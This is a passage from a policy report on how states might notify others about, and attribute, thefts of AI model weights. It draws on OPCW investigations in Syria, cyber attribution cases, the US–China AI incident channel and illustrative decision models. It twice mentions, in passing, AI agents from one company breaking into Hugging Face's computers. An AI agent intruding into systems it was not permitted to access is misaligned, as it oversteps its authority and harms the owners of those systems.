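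The Moscow Times (2018) reported that a proposal to curb the new power failed that November by 82 votes to 30. Russia and its allies also challenged the organisation's budget, so members had to vote on a budget they usually passed by consensus. The inspectors who established the facts and the team that named culprits now worked for the same organisation, so a government angry about an accusation could challenge the funding for both. WHO's members had feared a similar problem when they removed deliberate attacks from the health regulations in 2005. An office that forwards technical notices about stolen weights should therefore have a separate budget from any body that names thieves.

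The new Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019 and published its first findings on 8 April 2020. It concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017 and chlorine on the town's hospital on 25 March. Syria had refused the team access to the sites and to people and information in the country.

OPCW (2020) sets out the team's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", which required enough reliable information for "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that the suspect was involved. A court might issue an arrest warrant on that basis but would need more to convict. Unlike the governments that accused China over the Exchange hack, the team used one published standard throughout, so readers could compare its findings.

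It was also careful about how far up the hierarchy it placed the blame. It identified the brigade and the air bases and reasoned that such attacks happen only on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, but it did not have enough evidence to establish the specific chain of command. It could still name the Syrian state because an air force is a state organ. Investigators of a weight theft might trace the theft to a contractor, and they would then need evidence linking the contractor to a state before they could name that state.

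The team had no authority to make a final finding that Syria had broken the treaty. That was up to the member states, so establishing the facts, naming the culprit and judging it were three separate tasks. The next day, the Russian Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Comment by the Information and Press Department* (2020) nevertheless called the report a "political put-up job" by Western countries.

On 21 April 2021, nine days after the team's second report, the members suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office. It was the organisation's first suspension of any member, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021). DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* reported a vote of 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Those in favour made up 85% of the votes cast but only 64% of the countries taking part, so the motion would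 have failed if abstentions had counted. A quarter of the countries present abstained, even though the case involved nerve gas and the team had issued two reports.

### Years between the attack and the name

The joint mechanism had blamed Syria for Khan Shaykhun in under seven months. Its successor took much longer.

| Attack | Mission confirmed chemical use | Team named the culprit | Time from attack to name |
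|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 24 and 25 March 2017 | June 2018 | April 2020 | 3 years |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | March 2019 | January 2023 | 4 years 9 months |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | January 2022 | January 2026 | 9 years 3 months |

Some of the delay was political. Nobody had a mandate to name culprits between November 2017 and June 2018, and the new team then needed a year to start. The war and Syria's refusal to grant access also slowed the work. A body investigating stolen weights would not have to cross a front line, but even the seven months the mechanism took would be too long for countries trying to work out who might use the model against them.

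Later events strengthened the case against the former government. After Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, the new authorities gave the team full access to the country for the first time. For Kafr Zeita, the team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, OPCW (2026) reports. In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared chemical munitions, including bombs of the kind used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. The bombs show that Assad's government had hidden weapons it claimed to have given up, but not who flew the aircraft. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights by consensus in July 2026, DW reported.

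An attribution body can be right for years without being able to prove it to doubters. In Syria, the proof came when the accused government fell, and negotiators of a treaty on model weights cannot plan for that.

### Proposals for a cyber attribution body

RAND's *Stateless Attribution* (2017) proposed a consortium of technical and policy experts from companies, universities and elsewhere, but no formal government representatives. It would investigate major cyber incidents with the victims' cooperation and publish its findings for others to review. No state could veto its work, but it would have no right to any government's intelligence. After a theft of weights, some of the best-qualified experts might also work for the victim's competitors, and the developer would be reluctant to show them its network.

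Lu Chuanying, a cyber policy scholar at the Shanghai think tank SIIS, has suggested a UN regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments outside the Western alliances would have a formal place in it, so they might find its conclusions harder to dismiss as Western. But the nuclear model fits cyber operations poorly, because nuclear inspectors compare a state's declarations with what they can measure at its facilities, and no government is going to declare its hacking operations. If the regime depended on the Security Council for its mandate, a suspected state with a veto could end it, as Russia ended the joint mechanism.

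Eichensehr accepts that an international body could be useful but thinks it should supplement the present decentralised system, in which governments, companies and researchers make separate attributions and can check one another's. The shutdown of the joint mechanism supports her view, because it shows the risk of relying on a single official investigator. Kaspersky's discovery of the forged North Korean fingerprint shows how well independent checking can work, but outsiders may have little to check after a theft of weights.

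### Evidence that a body could share

Investigators of a weight theft would have one advantage over those in Syria, because the theft takes place in the developer's systems, probably in a country that wants the thief caught. The alleged chemical attacks took place in the suspect's own country, and its government could keep the team out.

Evidence of stolen weights is harder to share than a soil sample, which two laboratories can split and test without learning anything that its owner wants to hide. A developer's logs may contain customers' data and a detailed picture of its defences. The logs are easy to copy, but every copy comes from a record that the developer made and controlled. A digital fingerprint can prove that nobody has altered a log since the fingerprint was taken, but it cannot prove that the log was complete or that the intruder had not already edited it. An outside body would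 need access to the developer's machines as well as its files.

Secret intelligence is a bigger obstacle. The identification team for Kafr Zeita had staff from all five of the OPCW's regional groups, which helped it look impartial. A cyber attribution body with similarly broad membership would include people whose governments would like to know how American or British intelligence agencies had identified the thief. Those agencies would probably share their conclusion but withhold the source, and the body would have to trust them or ignore the best evidence available.

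Soil and blood samples from Syria showed which chemical the attackers had used, but not who the attackers were. To identify them, investigators used munition remnants, satellite images, witnesses and information from governments. They could also rule out any side that lacked the means to carry out an attack. In 2024 they blamed Islamic State for an attack at Marea partly because only that group had the means. Several states could steal weights from a well-defended developer, so ruling out those without the means would leave more than one suspect.

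If a treaty excluded names from notices and relied on a separate body to supply them, it would need a fallback in case that body failed. The treaty could let the notifying state name its suspect to the other parties if the body had not reported within, say, 60 days. A suspected state that blocked the investigation would then delay being named by only 60 days.

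## The US–China channel for AI incidents

A notice of stolen weights would go out within days, but an international body might take months to identify the thief, which could be one of the governments that received the notice. This problem is greatest between the United States and China, since each has models worth stealing and spies who could steal them. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither government's published summary of the agreement mentions stolen weights.

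### What the two governments agreed

Each government published its own account of the September summit. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua carried China's account, a list of eight points, in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American account is a White House fact sheet, which Berkowitz quotes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and Yonhap quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

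| | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to AI" | "risks and benefits related to SI" |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Channel | For "AI incidents" | For "SI incidents" |

The names differ because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use his term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference could matter because "super intelligence" usually means AI that surpasses people at everything, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident could say that no such system was involved. But it may not matter, since Trump uses the term for AI in general.

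Neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. Asia Times (2026) reported before the summit that protecting intellectual property would be near the top of the agenda, but the topic does not appear in either passage on AI. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what the two sides would tell each other.

### The November meeting

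Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has done much of the negotiating. On 10 November he said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents, although neither September text limits it to serious ones.

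Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but does not mention the channel. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump said both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions.

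It is unconfirmed whether officials also held the separate AI dialogue planned for November. They may have met without announcing it, or the leaders' conversation may have served as the promised exchange. China was more open about the Board of Trade, which also came out of this year's summits. Its commerce ministry announced that the board had first met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

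The two governments have not announced who will run the channel. An earlier AI dialogue, held in Geneva in 2024, did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The National Security Council and the State Department had led it for the United States, and the foreign ministry had led it for China. If the Treasury kept its leading role, Beijing would receive warnings of stolen weights from a department that also sanctions foreign hackers.

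Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the American think tank IAPS, suggest other hosts in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They made their proposal after Trump's visit to Beijing in May but before the September agreement. The State Department could run the American end with help from the government's AI testing centre, and China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. They prefer civilian agencies because bad relations disrupt military channels more. China left a defence telephone link unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and again during the balloon incident of 2023.

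### Would a theft of weights count?

Before the Shenzhen meeting, VOA asked several experts which incidents the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected one such incident to be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

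A theft of weights by human hackers fits these descriptions badly. It is an attack on an AI system, and the hackers can carry it out without AI. The developer's loss might count as serious economic harm, but the danger to other countries comes later, when someone runs the model. If the channel required physical harm first, it would have the same weakness as California's SB 53.

Triolo also said that each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, either government might not know about a theft in time to warn the other. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for using the channel.

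Elmgren and Koh want the channel to cover stolen weights, but only if the thieves are not working for a state. They would send "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" elsewhere and insist that the channel is "not a venue for attribution". This narrower problem has drawn some official interest. In May, Bessent said the US and China would discuss a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

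Their division makes sense politically, since both governments would want to stop a criminal gang from spreading a dangerous model. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, similarly argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks on shared risks if they meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and both see some value in taking part. But a government often will not know in the first days whether the thief worked for a state. Its choice of channel would also reveal its suspicions. If the United States normally reported thefts through the channel but did not report one, China could infer that it was the suspect as soon as it learned of the theft.

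A duty to report every theft of weights above an agreed threshold, whoever was responsible, would remove that clue. It would also sometimes require the United States to alert the state that committed the theft.

### What a guilty recipient would learn

A state that had stolen the weights could compare the notice with its own record of the operation. It would learn that the victim had discovered the theft, and probably how. It could also work out what the investigators had missed.

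Suppose the recipient state's hackers first got in through a contractor's account in January and then exploited a software flaw in March. If the notice dates the break-in to March and describes only the flaw, the hackers can tell that the contractor's account is probably still safe to use. The notifying state would have helped them keep their access, even though it didn't lie or reveal a secret source.

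| Item in the notice | What a guilty state could work out | A safer way to put it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the break-in | Whether investigators missed an earlier one | Give the date of discovery |
| Servers the thief used | Which to abandon and which are still safe | List only servers in the recipient's territory |
| Method of entry | Whether its other ways in are still unknown | Give the fix without the full history |
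| Files taken | Whether investigators know of everything it copied | Name the most dangerous model |
| Suspected state | Whether its disguise worked | Leave the name out |

Each of the safer versions makes the notice less useful to everyone else. Defenders in Japan, for example, might want the addresses of servers in Brazil to check whether their own computers had contacted them. The notifying state could give friendly governments the full list and China a shorter one, but if China found out, it would know it was under suspicion. The notifying state could instead treat all governments alike by sending each one only the addresses in its own territory, then share the rest privately with its allies.

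How much to reveal depends on how likely the recipient is to be guilty. Let *p* be that probability. If the recipient is innocent, the notifying state gains *b* from its help, and if it is guilty, the notifying state loses *d* because the thief adapts. Sending a notice is then worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pd*, or

*p* < *b* / (*b* + *d*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is 6 and *d* is 4 for a detailed notice, while *b* is 2 and *d* is 0.5 for a bare one. The detailed notice is worth sending if *p* is below 60%, and the bare one if *p* is below 80%. To choose between them, the notifying state should send the detailed notice if *p* is below about 53%, the bare one if *p* is between 53% and 80%, and neither if *p* is higher. A treaty that required a notice to every party would rule out sending nothing, so its drafters would have to allow bare notices.

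The calculation leaves out one possible benefit of warning a guilty state. A state that knows its theft has been discovered may use the model more cautiously, for fear that the next cyberattack will be traced to the stolen copy. Before it sends the details, the notifying state could also reduce *d* by closing the developer's compromised accounts and copying any evidence it can reach on foreign servers. But these steps take time, and other countries may need the warning sooner.

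### What an innocent recipient could do

If China had nothing to do with the theft, it could be one of the most useful countries to warn. The thief may have rented servers there, and the Chinese authorities could seize the machines or preserve their records, which American investigators could not do. Chinese developers could check whether the same intruder had broken into their networks. If the stolen model were later used in an attack on China, the Chinese government would be less likely to assume that the developer or the US government was behind it.

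A warning also gives an innocent state a chance to clear itself before anyone accuses it publicly. The state could provide records showing that a suspicious server belonged to a reseller, or that its own police were already investigating the customer. Investigators might have no other way to obtain these records.

The officials who receive the notice may not know whether their state was behind the theft. China's foreign ministry may be unaware of what contractors for the Ministry of State Security have done, and it would have to ask that ministry, which might itself be responsible. Even a sincere denial from a diplomat would therefore be weak evidence of innocence. The same would be true of an American diplomat answering a Chinese complaint about the NSA.

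### The Chinese complaint and the American reply

Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022) brought together experts from Carnegie and SIIS for *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* to look for a way to avoid this kind of dispute. Participants from both countries found the joint recommendations broadly acceptable, although they did not negotiate every word. The report covers public accusations of hacking in general and does not discuss AI models.

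Chinese experts complained that Washington makes accusations without enough evidence or a clear legal basis. They said that many of the claims are wrong and that the United States condemns hacking it does itself. They also argued that the accusations don't stop the hacking and make the problem harder to discuss. In their view, Washington makes them mainly to oppose China politically. China is nearly always the accused, which helps explain why its experts pay so much attention to the standard of proof.

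The Americans replied that the Chinese government controls its networks well enough to know whether an accusation is true, even if the Chinese public does not. They added that no government would reveal its best intelligence sources to satisfy the state it was spying on, and that security companies have to warn their customers. Much of the Chinese argument therefore looked to the Americans like an attempt to evade responsibility.

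The American reply is more persuasive for a private message than for a public one. If Beijing can check for itself, a private message needs only enough detail to identify the operation. Other governments cannot check this way, so they have reason to ask for evidence before repeating an accusation. But the claim that Beijing always knows is too strong. Criminals hack from China as they do elsewhere, and American officials did not know in July that an American company's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

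The experts agreed that the two governments should discuss what evidence would be convincing. The governments could use a channel for AI incidents to do this before any theft occurs. They could agree, for example, that an accusation must identify the date, the model and at least one server, so that the accused government has something to investigate.

### Objecting in private first

Levite and colleagues suggest that a state with a complaint raise it privately with officials of the suspected state, provided that the suspected state agrees to investigate. The suspected state would then report what it found and what it had done to prevent a repetition. The two governments would agree on a buffer period for this. If the suspected state had not shown good will by the end of that period, the complaining state could go public. Both governments would have to treat each other's complaints in the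 same way.

A chapter of the report cites a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent. In the 1960s their ships and aircraft had harassed one another at close range, sometimes fatally. The two governments agreed on rules against dangerous manoeuvres, a way to raise complaints through their naval attachés, and annual meetings to review them. This reduced the pressure to respond publicly to each incident. The agreement shows that rivals can handle complaints privately, but a captain whose ship has been rammed usually knows which country is responsible, and the victim of a weight theft may not.

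A buffer period before any public accusation would give the accuser time to discover a mistake. OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face intrusion five days after the victim disclosed it, so two weeks of private consultation would have been long enough to avoid wrongly blaming China in public. But a guilty state could use that time to destroy evidence, invent a culprit or prepare its denial. The buffer should therefore delay only the accusation, and other countries should receive the technical warning at once.

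The complaining state would also find it hard to tell whether a thief had made amends. The report suggests that this state could use its own surveillance to watch for corrective action. That might work for a hacking campaign, because the victim can see whether the break-ins stop, but no surveillance could confirm that every copy of stolen weights was gone. The complaining state should instead request steps that outsiders can check, such as shutting down a server or handing over its records.

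A recipient's failure to answer would be weak evidence of its guilt. China did not answer calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, as Elmgren and Koh recount, even though China was the victim. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a recipient would ignore a request 90% of the time when guilty and 60% of the time when innocent, silence should raise the notifying state's estimate of the recipient's guilt from 50% to only 60%.

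The report calls it "unrealistic" to expect Washington to give up public accusations without credible assurances that China would act on private ones. The published texts of the September agreement contain no such assurance. Only weeks before the agreement, Washington had publicly accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation. American officials sometimes complain privately first, and the report says they are more likely to go public when they get no constructive answer.

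A second proposal would ask less of Beijing. Washington could announce, without naming the state, that an intrusion was "state-sponsored", that it was confident it knew which state was responsible, and that it had responded or would respond. If Chinese officials did not engage and the intrusions continued, Washington could go back to naming China. According to the report, journalists would probably name the country anyway, as they did in Australia in 2020, but Beijing could still answer privately without having to rebut an official accusation.

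### A request that accuses nobody

The United Nations' experts offer a way to approach a suspected state without accusing it. Their 2021 report appears to go further than their 2015 caution about territory, by accepting that a state can notify another that someone is misusing its territory without implying that the notified state is responsible. Diplomats should quote the exact paragraph in any real request, because the recipient could dispute a loose paraphrase.

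A private request on that model might run:

> "On 3 May someone used servers in your territory, listed in the annex, to copy the weights of an AI model from a developer in our country. We ask you to preserve the servers' records and tell us within 14 days who used them. We do not imply by this request that your government is responsible for the theft."

The notifying state could send this request honestly whether or not it suspected the recipient, because "someone" does not rule out a government. It could send the same text to every country where the thief had used a server, so the request would not single out any recipient. A rule against naming the suspected state in notices would still allow the request.

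The request would also put the recipient on notice, which matters because the 2015 UN norm on the use of a state's territory covers only what a government knowingly allows. A government that received the list and left the servers running could no longer say it was unaware of them. It could still argue that copying a file was not a wrongful act under international law.

However, the request works only if the technical evidence leads to the suspected state. If the thief used servers in Argentina and Norway, and the only link to China was an intercepted conversation, the United States would have nothing in China to ask about. Sending the request to Beijing anyway would suggest that it had another source, and Chinese intelligence would start looking for that source.

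## The cases compared and three rules tested

The sender of a notice can ask for server records to be preserved without accusing anyone, but must still decide what to tell other countries about the suspect. RUSI's *Public Cyber Attribution in the Global South* treats public attribution as a spectrum from official silence to an official statement that names a state-linked culprit. The seven cases below cover most of that spectrum.

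| Case | Name given | How soon | Stated confidence | Response of the accused | Observable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM theft, 2015 | China, as "leading suspect" in a remark | Formal accusation only in 2020 | None | Denial | No public penalty for this theft |
| Syria, chemical attacks | Syrian forces and Islamic State | From under 7 months to over 9 years | "Confident", later "reasonable grounds" | Syria refused access; its ally Russia ended the first body | Syria lost its vote in the OPCW |
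| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | North Korea, by forged code; Russia, by unnamed officials and later Britain | About 2 weeks for the leak, 2 years 8 months for Britain | Nothing outsiders could check in the leak | Denial | US charges on the day of Britain's statement |
| Microsoft Exchange, 2021 | Hackers linked to the Chinese state; only China's territory in the EU's text | 139 days after the fixes | "High" (US), "almost certain" (UK), none (EU) | Denial and counter-accusation | No sanctions that day; charges in 2025 |
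| Singapore, 2025 | UNC3886, but no state | About 4 months into the response | "Confidence" about the group only | China's embassy criticised the media | No open quarrel between ministers |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Nobody, until OpenAI came forward | 5 days after disclosure | None | Admission | No official accused an innocent state |
| Distillation, 2026 | Six Chinese companies; their government as "likely" aware | Almost 2 years after the alleged start | "Likely", for awareness only | Denial | No sanctions for distillation by early December |

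No government officially blamed a state within 72 hours in any of the hacking and distillation cases. The culprit gave the fastest correct answer, after five days. Several governments had a suspect long before they announced one, so these times don't show how quickly investigators can work. Prosecutors took longer still. On the day Britain blamed Russia for the Olympic attack, the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers, on average about three years after the alleged acts, according to CSIS's *Games States Play in Cyberspace*.

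Careful wording did little to prevent denials. China rejected an official's offhand remark in 2015, a coordinated accusation in 2021 and a claim of mere awareness in 2026. It also protested in 2025, even though Singapore had not mentioned China. Its threats were more about penalties than about wording, so a notifying state may gain more by keeping sanctions out of a notice than by softening the language. But China was the suspect in four of the seven cases, and other governments may react differently.

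The last column is the least reliable part of the table. Nobody knows what China would have done if the allies had stayed silent in 2021, and the seven cases are too few and too varied to settle such questions.

### What a government weighs

Egloff and Smeets designed their public attribution framework for a government that is free to choose. The government first decides what it wants from an accusation, then considers whether four things help or hinder: its intelligence, the severity of the incident, the geopolitical situation and what it can do afterwards.

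A government that names the state behind an attack may want to set norms, coerce the attacker, force it to rebuild its tools, help others defend themselves, build a community of like-minded states or raise the standing of its own agencies. A notice of stolen weights serves mainly to help others defend themselves, and naming the state can contribute to that. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said network owners patched a flaw faster when the NSA told them that a state's intelligence service was exploiting it. She explained that they had more alerts than they could handle, and the name helped them choose which to act on. She was defending her own agency's practice, but her explanation is plausible.

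Intelligence covers both how sure the government is and what an accusation would reveal. Egloff and Smeets add that disclosure can produce intelligence, because an intruder who hurries to clean up may expose more of its operation. A weight thief who has already left the network would have less to clean up. The government must also consider whether it can keep its suspicion private, which it can't do for long if the developer or a security firm is about to publish.

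The severity of a theft of weights is hard to judge early, because its worst effects depend on what the thief does later. On the first day it looks like espionage, which Egloff and Smeets consider a poor subject for setting norms, since most states engage in it.

The geopolitical situation includes the government's relationship with the suspected state, which may be an ally, since allies also hack one another. Follow-on actions include sanctions, joint statements and prosecutions, and an early accusation can prejudice a trial. Other states also watch how governments respond, and Egloff and Smeets mention the argument that publicity about Russian influence operations encouraged Iran to expand its own.

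Their main example shows how long a government may wait even with excellent evidence. On 13 April 2018, Dutch counter-intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car near the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment for hacking its network. The Dutch had little intelligence to lose by announcing this, but they waited until 4 October, 174 days later, and used some of the time to gather support. Within a day of the announcement, seventeen other states and two international organisations had joined or backed it.

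A duty to name the suspect within 72 hours would prevent the government from deciding for itself how to handle timing and diplomacy. A ban on naming the suspect would forgo any benefit of doing so. The permissive rule lets the government weigh everything as it does now, which is probably why most governments would prefer it. But the framework assigns no weights to its considerations, so two governments could apply it in good faith to the same theft and reach different decisions.

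### Whether naming stops the hackers

Few researchers have measured how exposure affects hacking groups. In Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), nine postgraduates compared public disclosures with the later activity of eight groups, then interviewed experts in government, industry and universities. The table gives some of their findings.

| Group | Disclosure | What followed |
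|---|---|---|
| APT1 (China) | Mandiant's report, 2013 | Halted for over a month; back to normal after 153 days |
| APT1 (China) | US indictment, 2014 | No recognisable activity |
| APT10 (China) | Industry report, 2017 | Halted for 8–10 weeks |
| APT10 (China) | US indictment, 2018 | Disappeared |
| APT34 (Iran) | Leak about its tools and members | Halted for 8–10 weeks |
| APT28 (Russia) | US indictment, 2018 | Halted for about three months |
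| APT29 (Russia) | Several reports | No pause, and sometimes more activity |
| Lazarus (North Korea) | US indictment, 2018 | Carried on |

The Columbia team concluded that disclosures often caused friction but failed to deter. Even the two Chinese groups that vanished had probably transferred their staff and targets to other groups. The study is qualitative and relies on public sources, so a group that changed its tools and name could appear to have stopped.

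Much of the friction seems to have come from technical detail. APT1 relied on custom malware, which it had to rebuild after Mandiant described it. A notice of stolen weights could cause the same friction without naming a state. Being named may matter more to some governments than others. The Columbia team thought China disliked the embarrassment because it wanted to attract foreign business, while Russia welcomed the publicity because it made the country look powerful.

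Other assessments are similar. Lawfare called US indictments of Chinese hackers a "magnificent failure" when judged by their publicly stated aims, though it could not rule out that they helped in combination with trade measures or secret operations. Computer Weekly reports that a RUSI study of cyber sanctions found the practical impact of accusations and sanctions "highly uneven". The Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* (2026) reports that participants at Geneva Cyber Week in May 2026 were still discussing whether the prospect of attribution could dissuade states.

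These findings offer even less hope after a theft of weights. A ten-week pause by a hacking group helps its victims somewhat, but it leaves the stolen model in the thief's hands.

### Whether naming leads to escalation

The evidence on escalation comes mostly from surveys, which measure whether the public would support retaliation. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) reports an experiment in which 2,025 Americans chose between hypothetical scenarios. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), the scenarios varied the suspect and the certainty of the attribution. For example, one scenario might give 70% certainty that China was responsible, and the other 40% certainty that Britain was. Respondents supported retaliation less when the attribution was less certain. But they gave allies more benefit of the doubt than rivals, and their party loyalties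 also affected their answers.

If a notice leaked that named a rival state as the thief with 60% confidence, the public might pay too little attention to the 40% chance that the state was innocent. The stated doubt would then do little to protect an innocent rival, which would need it most.

A second experiment, *Responding to uncertainty* (2023), varied the type of attack, its damage, and the certainty and timing of the attribution. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack, and depended most on how certain and prompt the attribution was. Scale may matter in other circumstances, since earlier surveys reviewed in the paper found that respondents supported retaliation after attacks with casualties but preferred restraint after electoral interference. A theft of weights would initially be closer to electoral interference.

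Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave found that the American public prefers to answer a cyberattack with another cyberattack and supports escalation only under some conditions. In The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), they explain that support for harsher responses rises gradually with the perceived severity of an attack, without a clear threshold.

These surveys asked people what a government should do about an imaginary attack, so they don't show that naming a state leads the accusing government to retaliate. A confidential notice also might never reach the public. The results do suggest that any notice naming a state should include the level of certainty, in case the notice becomes public.

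### One invented theft

In a hypothetical theft, someone copies the weights of a frontier model, and the developer's government must notify other states within 72 hours. By then, its investigators think there is a 60% chance that a particular state was responsible. After six months, they put the chance at 90%. These figures and all the values in the calculations that follow are illustrative.

If the investigators' percentages are accurate, an average of four in ten notices that name a suspect with 60% confidence will be wrong, compared with one in ten at 90% confidence.

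They cannot be the same ten thefts, however. If the early suspect is guilty in only six, honest investigators cannot end up 90% sure of it in all ten, so the later evidence must sometimes clear the suspect. If there were thirty thefts, each with a suspect 60% likely to be guilty, eighteen of the suspects would be guilty. After six months, the evidence might have cleared ten suspects and raised the probability of guilt to 90% for the other twenty. Naming all thirty at 72 hours would produce eighteen correct accusations and twelve false ones. Waiting six months would produce the same eighteen correct accusations and only two false ones, but would delay every correct one.

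Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the confidence in the suspect, expressed as a probability. A correct name brings a benefit *B*, and a wrong one causes a loss *L*. The notifying state also pays a cost *C* either way, for example by exposing an intelligence source. If silence is worth zero, naming the suspect has an expected value of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *C*. This is positive when

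*p* > (*L* + *C*) / (*B* + *L*).

The table applies the formula to four sets of illustrative values.

| *B* | *L* | *C* | Threshold | Expected value at 60% | Expected value at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 75% | −1.8 | +1.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 100% | −4.8 | −1.2 |
| 12 | 8 | 1 | 45% | +3.0 | +9.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 90% | −3.0 | 0 |

With the values in the top row, the government should not name the suspect at 72 hours but should at six months. If *C* rises to 4, naming is never worthwhile, because the government would only break even if it were completely certain. Naming is also never worthwhile at any other values where *C* is at least as large as *B*, whatever the size of *L*. More investigation can reduce the risk of naming the wrong state, but it cannot make a source safe to expose. A government in the United States' position after the OPM theft could therefore withhold the name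 indefinitely even if it had no doubt who was responsible.

If a correct name is worth 12, perhaps because other countries expect an attack within days, naming the state is better than silence even at 60% confidence. In the bottom row, the benefit of a correct name falls from 4 to 2 while the investigators work, so naming is no longer better than silence by the time they reach 90%.

### Requiring the name

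The case for a duty to name the suspect is strongest when the notifying state bears the losses and other countries get most of the benefit. Suppose a correct name is worth 4 to the notifying state and another 8 to everyone else. The notifying state's threshold is 75%, but if the other values stay the same, the threshold for all countries together is 45%. At 60% confidence, the other countries would be better off with the name, but the notifying state would withhold it.

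A duty to name the suspected state would also make governments less selective about whom they accuse. Governments that can choose may accuse rivals and spare allies and trading partners. Australia, for example, spared a trading partner when it kept its finding about China secret. If every notice had to name a suspect, recipients could compare notices over several years and see whether one state kept appearing. A named state would also find it harder to claim that its accuser had singled it out.

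The duty works by penalizing silence. If the penalty for breaching it were 2, silence would be worth −2 to the notifying state, and in the 75% case the threshold would fall to 58%. The government would then name its suspect at 72 hours, as the treaty intended, and be wrong in four thefts out of ten. The penalty makes both correct and wrong names more likely to appear. Requiring a minimum level of confidence would prevent many of the errors, but few notices would reach that level in three days.

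Governments would be most tempted to claim falsely that they had no suspect when the suspect is an ally or a source is at risk, which are the cases the duty is meant for. A cautious government might even delay declaring a theft, since the 72 hours would not start until it did. Other countries would then lose the technical warning as well as the name.

### Permitting it

The permissive rule lets a government name the suspect when the warning is urgent and wait when the evidence is poor. In the invented theft, a government with a threshold of 75% would leave the name out at 72 hours, while one expecting imminent attacks could include it. The treaty's drafters would not have to predict which considerations would matter. This rule would also be the easiest to negotiate, since many governments already regard attribution as their own decision.

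But once governments are allowed to name a suspect, recipients will draw conclusions when a notice doesn't name one. Suppose that before a notice arrives, recipients think there is a 50% chance that a rival of the notifying state took the weights, a 20% chance that a trading partner did and a 30% chance that no state was involved. They also expect the notifying state to name a guilty rival 80% of the time but a guilty trading partner only 10%. The notice then arrives and names no state.

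| Culprit | Before the notice | Chance of no name | After a notice with no name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 50% | 20% | 17% |
| Trading partner | 20% | 90% | 31% |
| No state | 30% | 100% | 52% |

The missing name makes the trading partner look about 50% more likely to be guilty than before, even though the notifying state has not accused it. An innocent partner would have no accusation to answer. The notifying state could write that the omission means nothing, but recipients who knew its habits would have little reason to believe that statement.

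If everyone had to leave the suspected state's name out of the first notice, recipients would learn nothing from the omission, and the probabilities would stay at 50%, 20% and 30%.

### Excluding it

A ban on naming the suspect also lets a government warn others without first deciding whether to risk a quarrel with that state, so it should lead to more notices. If a notice is worth 5 to its recipients with a name and 3 without one, a ban is better than a requirement to name whenever it produces over two-thirds more notices. For example, nine notices without names would be worth 27 in total, and five with names would be worth 25. Nobody has tested whether a ban would increase the number of notices that much.

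*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson's study of the spread of nuclear weapons, argues that exposing violations can also damage the rule that forbids them. Publicity can reveal that violations are more common than other states thought, and it can make the danger from the violator more obvious. Either effect can persuade other states to break the rule too.

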